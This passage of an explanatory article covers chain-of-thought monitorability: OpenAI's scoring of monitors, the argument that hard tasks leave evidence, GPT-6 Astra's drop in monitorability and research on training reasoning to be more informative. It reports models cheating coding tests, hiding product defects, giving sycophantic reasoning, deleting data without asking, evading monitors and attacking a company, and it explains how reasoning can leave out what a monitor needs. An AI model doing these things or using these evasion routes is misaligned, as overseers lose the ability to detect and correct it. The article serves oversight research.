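- In outcome-property tests, the researchers can reliably measure something about the result, such as whether a program cheats its tests. The monitor has to predict it from the model's reasoning or actions.

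OpenAI scores the monitor with g-mean², which is the true positive rate multiplied by the true negative rate. The true positive rate is the share of cases containing the behaviour in which the monitor flags it, and the true negative rate is the share of cases without the behaviour that the monitor lets pass.

Suppose a model uses a hint in 100 of 1,000 replies. The monitor flags 80 of those 100, and also 90 of the other 900. It correctly flags 80% of the replies that used the hint and correctly leaves 90% of the others unflagged, so it scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that never flagged anything would classify 900 of the 1,000 replies correctly, but would score 0 × 1 = 0. One that flagged everything would also score 0, and one that flagged half the replies at random would score about 0.25.

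The score doesn't measure how likely a single flag is to be right. In this example, 80 of the 170 flags are correct. If the model used the hint in only one reply in 1,000, the same monitor would still score 0.72 but would raise about 100 false alarms and at most one correct flag per 1,000 replies. False alarms matter little if a flag just makes the model try again, but a lot if it wakes an engineer.

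### What helped the monitors

In almost every setting that OpenAI studied, monitors that read a model's written steps did substantially better than monitors that saw only its actions and final outputs. Monitors also benefited more from extra time to reason when they could read the steps. OpenAI found most leading reasoning models fairly monitorable, but scores were very low on Scruples, which tests whether a monitor can detect that a model is trying to please the user.

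Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. Anthropic's finding that traces that left out a hint were longer than those that mentioned it doesn't necessarily contradict this, because Anthropic compared individual replies, whereas OpenAI compared levels of reasoning effort. Raising the effort can lead a model to write more of the information a monitor needs, even if the longest traces at any one level are often long for another reason, such as a hard question.

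OpenAI also trained a series of models of different sizes and compared them at equal ability. A developer could run a smaller model at higher effort instead of a large one at low effort and get nearly the same ability, with reasoning that is easier to monitor. The smaller model writes many more tokens, an increase OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. The size of this tax is uncertain because OpenAI trained each model only once and one of them didn't fit the trend.

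It also helped when the researchers asked a model afterwards whether it had used the hint in a meaningful way. The model's new reasoning about the question was more informative for the monitor than its reply. Hao and colleagues saw a similar difference between reasoning and replies when models whose reasoning plainly rejected Einstein gave other reasons for leaving him out.

Reinforcement learning didn't noticeably harm monitorability in the two large training runs that OpenAI examined, and improved it early in training. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) describes a similar improvement in models trained on checkable answers. But letting those models write longer text during training could reduce the improvement, even when the longer text made them perform better.

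All of these results come from tests. A model may recognise a test and behave differently, and each evaluation covers only one kind of behaviour.

### Why a hard task should leave evidence

These experiments show that written steps help monitors, but not that they necessarily do. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical argument that they must help. It is a position paper by about 40 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations.

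The argument relies on a limit on how many operations an ordinary transformer can do in a row before it has to write a result down. If a model solves a task that it can't solve without writing, the text must contain information that the solution depends on. Because models learn to write from human language, people can usually read that information. Korbak and colleagues add that the most severe harms, such as a model secretly copying itself to another computer, probably require long planning, so some of that planning should appear in the text.

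The first part follows from the design of the network, and the theorems of Li and colleagues support it. The rest depends on evidence. A model could in principle give words private meanings, and Korbak and colleagues leave open whether the worst harms require difficult reasoning.

Another limit of the argument is that a model has to write out only some of its reasoning, which may not include the part a monitor is looking for. A model might need pages of working to repair a program but hardly any to decide to copy the expected outputs. When a model doesn't need to write something down, a monitor has to rely on the model's tendency to write it down anyway. Korbak and colleagues call this tendency the propensity to think out loud and consider it less robust than the necessity to do so. Most of the hint experiments test propensity, since following a hint takes almost no calculation.

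This may be why *Monitorability as a Free Gift* reports lower monitorability on harder tasks, although one might expect the opposite from the argument. A hard task forces more information into the text, but a monitor still has to find the relevant part and understand it.

The guarantee weakens as models learn to do more without writing. Suppose a task takes 60 operations in a row. A model that can do 5 operations between written results has to write at least 11 intermediate results before the answer. A model that can do 30 has to write only one, and a model that can do 60 doesn't have to write any, so the monitor has less to read even though the task is equally hard. The guarantee doesn't cover tasks a model can do entirely without writing, and the range of such tasks can grow through training, as it did with internalised multiplication, or through a deeper network.

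Korbak and colleagues therefore asked developers to measure monitorability, publish the results with each new model and consider them when choosing a design. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, was a co-author.

### GPT-6 Astra against GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, reports that the new model is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. The longer *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls the decrease in the monitorability of the model's written reasoning substantial.

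OpenAI used the tests from its 2025 study, with a few additions, and varied what the monitor could see. A monitor that read only the reasoning did worse with Astra than with Sol at most reasoning lengths, though the gap narrowed as the reasoning got longer. A monitor that saw everything, which is how OpenAI monitors Astra in use, also did worse with Astra at most lengths. Only a monitor limited to actions and final outputs did better with Astra.

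Most of the decrease came from Astra writing less. Its reasoning was more often empty or nearly empty, and it often lacked the evidence the monitor needed. When OpenAI compared long traces of equal length, the gap largely closed in three of the tests. But Astra is still harder to monitor at an ordinary setting such as medium effort, where it writes much less than Sol and scored lower on almost every test.

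In two tests the gap remained even when the traces were long. One adds a patient's opinion to a health question. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but Astra's reasoning gave what looked like independent grounds for them, much like the reasoning of the model that argued for fish in Anthropic's experiment. The other test sets impossible coding tasks. Sol tended to describe a workaround openly as bypassing a constraint, while Astra often described it as a normal way to organise code. OpenAI doesn't think this wording is necessarily deliberate.

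The better results from monitoring actions and outputs were partly real. In two tests, Astra's final answers acknowledged what had influenced them more often than Sol's did. In two others, the difference came mostly from the monitor misjudging Sol.

OpenAI also found that Astra could do far more than earlier models without any written reasoning. The UK government's AI Security Institute measured this with competition mathematics problems, using the time a person needs to solve a problem as its length. It estimated that, without writing any steps, Astra can solve 30.9-minute problems half the time, while GPT-5.6 Sol can do so only for 3.6-minute problems. The institute warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its figure. It also found that Astra's written reasoning was more compressed than Sol's and had more unclear phrases, but was generally understandable.

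This change weakens the argument from necessity. OpenAI has no plans to offer Astra with its reasoning off, but a model that can solve a half-hour problem without writing out its reasoning can also leave much out of its written reasoning when reasoning is on. Astra sometimes succeeded when OpenAI instructed it to avoid detection, though apparently not on tasks that required long written reasoning.

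OpenAI released Astra anyway, mainly because it judged the model better behaved. On 54,218 tasks based on its employees' past coding work, its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. A model that is harder to monitor could receive fewer flags without behaving better, but that probably doesn't explain most of the difference, because many of the serious cases were visible actions, such as deleting stored data without asking. The counts are weaker evidence about motives that would appear only in the reasoning.

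### What is known about Astra's design

Some outside researchers suspected another cause. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future...*, describes a report by The Information, a technology publication, that part of Astra is a looped transformer, which runs some of its layers several times before writing a token. Kahn writes that Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers replied that the company had limited the use of loops to keep the reasoning readable. This implies that Astra uses some loops, but they did not say how many. Pachocki said that OpenAI would give details later.

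He also wrote that monitoring might become harder, but for reasons "not contingent on architecture changes". In the system card, OpenAI makes the narrower claim that it is quite confident architecture changes don't explain why Astra is better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. This doesn't rule out that loops increased what Astra can do without writing, or contributed to its shorter traces. An outside commentary, *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, expresses doubt that the loss of monitorability is mostly or entirely unrelated to loops.

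The published evidence can't settle this. Running layers repeatedly would let a model do more between tokens, but so might better pretraining. OpenAI could test this by training two models that differ only in whether they loop their layers, then comparing them at equal ability. If both wrote equally informative reasoning, Pachocki would be right that the architecture isn't the cause.

The critics Kahn interviewed or quoted had different worries. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote before Pachocki's reply that OpenAI would be crossing one of the industry's few red lines if the report was true. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, called the use of loops "potentially reckless". He pointed out that reading the models' reasoning was one of the few ways to reconstruct an incident in July, when several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face on their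 own. Several other experts worried less about Astra than that other companies might follow its example and use more loops until none of a model's reasoning was readable. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher and a co-author of the 2025 position paper, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide technical standard.

Pachocki agreed with much of the concern, if not with the suspected cause. Three days after the release, Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, wrote that OpenAI's ability to rely on monitoring written reasoning was "progressively diminishing". He gave three reasons:

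- Models now mix reasoning with messages to people, tool use and exchanges with other AI systems. Developers have to supervise many of those exchanges, which makes it harder to leave the reasoning itself alone.
- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
- Better pretraining makes models much more capable without any written reasoning.

OpenAI has tried not to reward or punish what a model writes in its reasoning. Pachocki says this was the main reason OpenAI hid the reasoning of o1-preview, its first reasoning model, from customers. If people could read the reasoning, the company would face pressure to train the model to make it look good, and the model might learn to leave out whatever looked bad.

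He hopes that new training methods and monitors that read a network's internal activity can make up for some of the loss. He also told reporters that OpenAI had discussed "potential concrete standards" with outside organisations, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026). The 2025 paper asked for monitorability to be evaluated and reported, and the European Union's code of practice already makes this a formal filing to the EU's AI Office, according to *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026).

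### Training a model to write informative reasoning

If training can make reasoning less informative, it might also make it more informative. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) developed the theory behind one such attempt in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*. They showed that a monitor can benefit from a model's reasoning only if the reasoning contains information about the output. Even then, the monitor may be unable to extract that information.

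In October, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, turned that condition into a reward. The model answers the same question several times, with a separate trace each time. The program then calculates how probable each answer is after its own trace and after each of the other traces:

reward = [log(probability after its own trace) − log(average probability after all the traces)] ÷ number of tokens in the answer

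Suppose there are two traces, and the single-token answer "yes" has a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and 0.2 after the other. The average is 0.5, so the reward is log(0.8/0.5), or 0.47. If "yes" had a probability of 0.8 after both traces, the reward would be 0, because its own trace would be no more useful than the other for predicting the answer.

A model could game this reward by inventing a code in which a harmless phrase in the trace meant it was about to cheat. To discourage this, the researchers added a penalty for changing which answers follow a given trace. They also capped the highest rewards so that training would concentrate on the least informative traces. The training doesn't use a monitor, so the model doesn't learn what would satisfy a particular one.

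The method was tested on three models whose earlier training had made their reasoning less informative. One was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that wrote code to pass the tests it could see and rarely revealed this in its reasoning. For comparison, the Qwen model was also trained with a reward for longer reasoning.

| Qwen model | Cheated | Solved the task properly | Cheating that the monitor caught | False alarms |
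|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| After reward for length | 64.4% | 26.5% | 3.9% | 3.0% |
| After reward for information | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

On OpenAI's measure, the reward for information raised the monitor's score from about 0.01 to 0.36. The reward for length made the traces just as long but raised the score only to about 0.04. With the reward for information, the monitor still missed more than 60% of the remaining cheating. But because the model cheated much less, undetected cheating fell from about 85% of all replies to 17%.

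Most of that improvement came from a change in behaviour. Anwar and colleagues distinguish revelation, in which a model does the same thing but writes about it more openly, from replacement, in which it reasons and acts differently. In this experiment, the model mostly moved to reasoning that already led to correct code. That is welcome, but it means the method changes the behaviour it's supposed to reveal.

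Another model was a customer-service version of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B that had learned to hide product defects. After training, it denied defects in 24.5% of relevant conversations instead of 55.6%, and the monitor caught 93.1% of the remaining denials instead of 39.5%.

The weakest results came from a version of GPT-OSS-120B that the researchers had trained to reason briefly. They scored its traces from 0 to 4 on whether a person can follow the reasoning and whether it contains everything needed to reach the output, two criteria from *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025). On GPQA Diamond, the training for brevity had lowered the average score from 3.79 to 3.48. The new training recovered 56.3% of that loss and kept 80.2% of the reduction in tokens. It recovered only 42.4% of the loss on MMLU-Pro and 23.6% on AIME,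 so the paper's claim that the method recovers "most or all" of the lost monitorability overstates these results. A simple reward for length was also competitive in this experiment.

The method also helped a model whose reasoning had not been degraded. The researchers trained a small model from the R1-Distill series on three sets of harmful requests, then had a monitor read part of its reasoning and predict whether its reply would be safe. The monitor's accuracy, averaged over safe and unsafe replies, rose from 63.8% to 74.6% on one set and by about 5 points on each of the others. Guessing would score 50%. The reasoning traces got slightly shorter, so longer reasoning can't explain the gain.

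There is weaker evidence that the reasoning had more effect on the answer. The share of traces with at least one passage that clearly changed the probability of the answer rose in every comparison, for example from 41.9% to 45.5% on GPQA Diamond, but the uncertainty ranges overlap heavily.

The method applies training pressure directly to the written reasoning, which developers have mostly tried to avoid. Korbak and colleagues had warned that such pressure could make reasoning less faithful, though they allowed that some forms of it might be worth the risk. Keeping monitors out of the training reduces the risk of teaching a model to fool them. Anwar and colleagues say they still need to find out whether the gains persist through further training and deliberate attempts at evasion.

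The reward is also least useful on problems that a model can solve without written steps. If the model would give the correct answer with equal confidence after any trace, every trace gets a reward of zero, whether or not it explains the solution. As models solve more problems without writing, more of their traces will get no reward.
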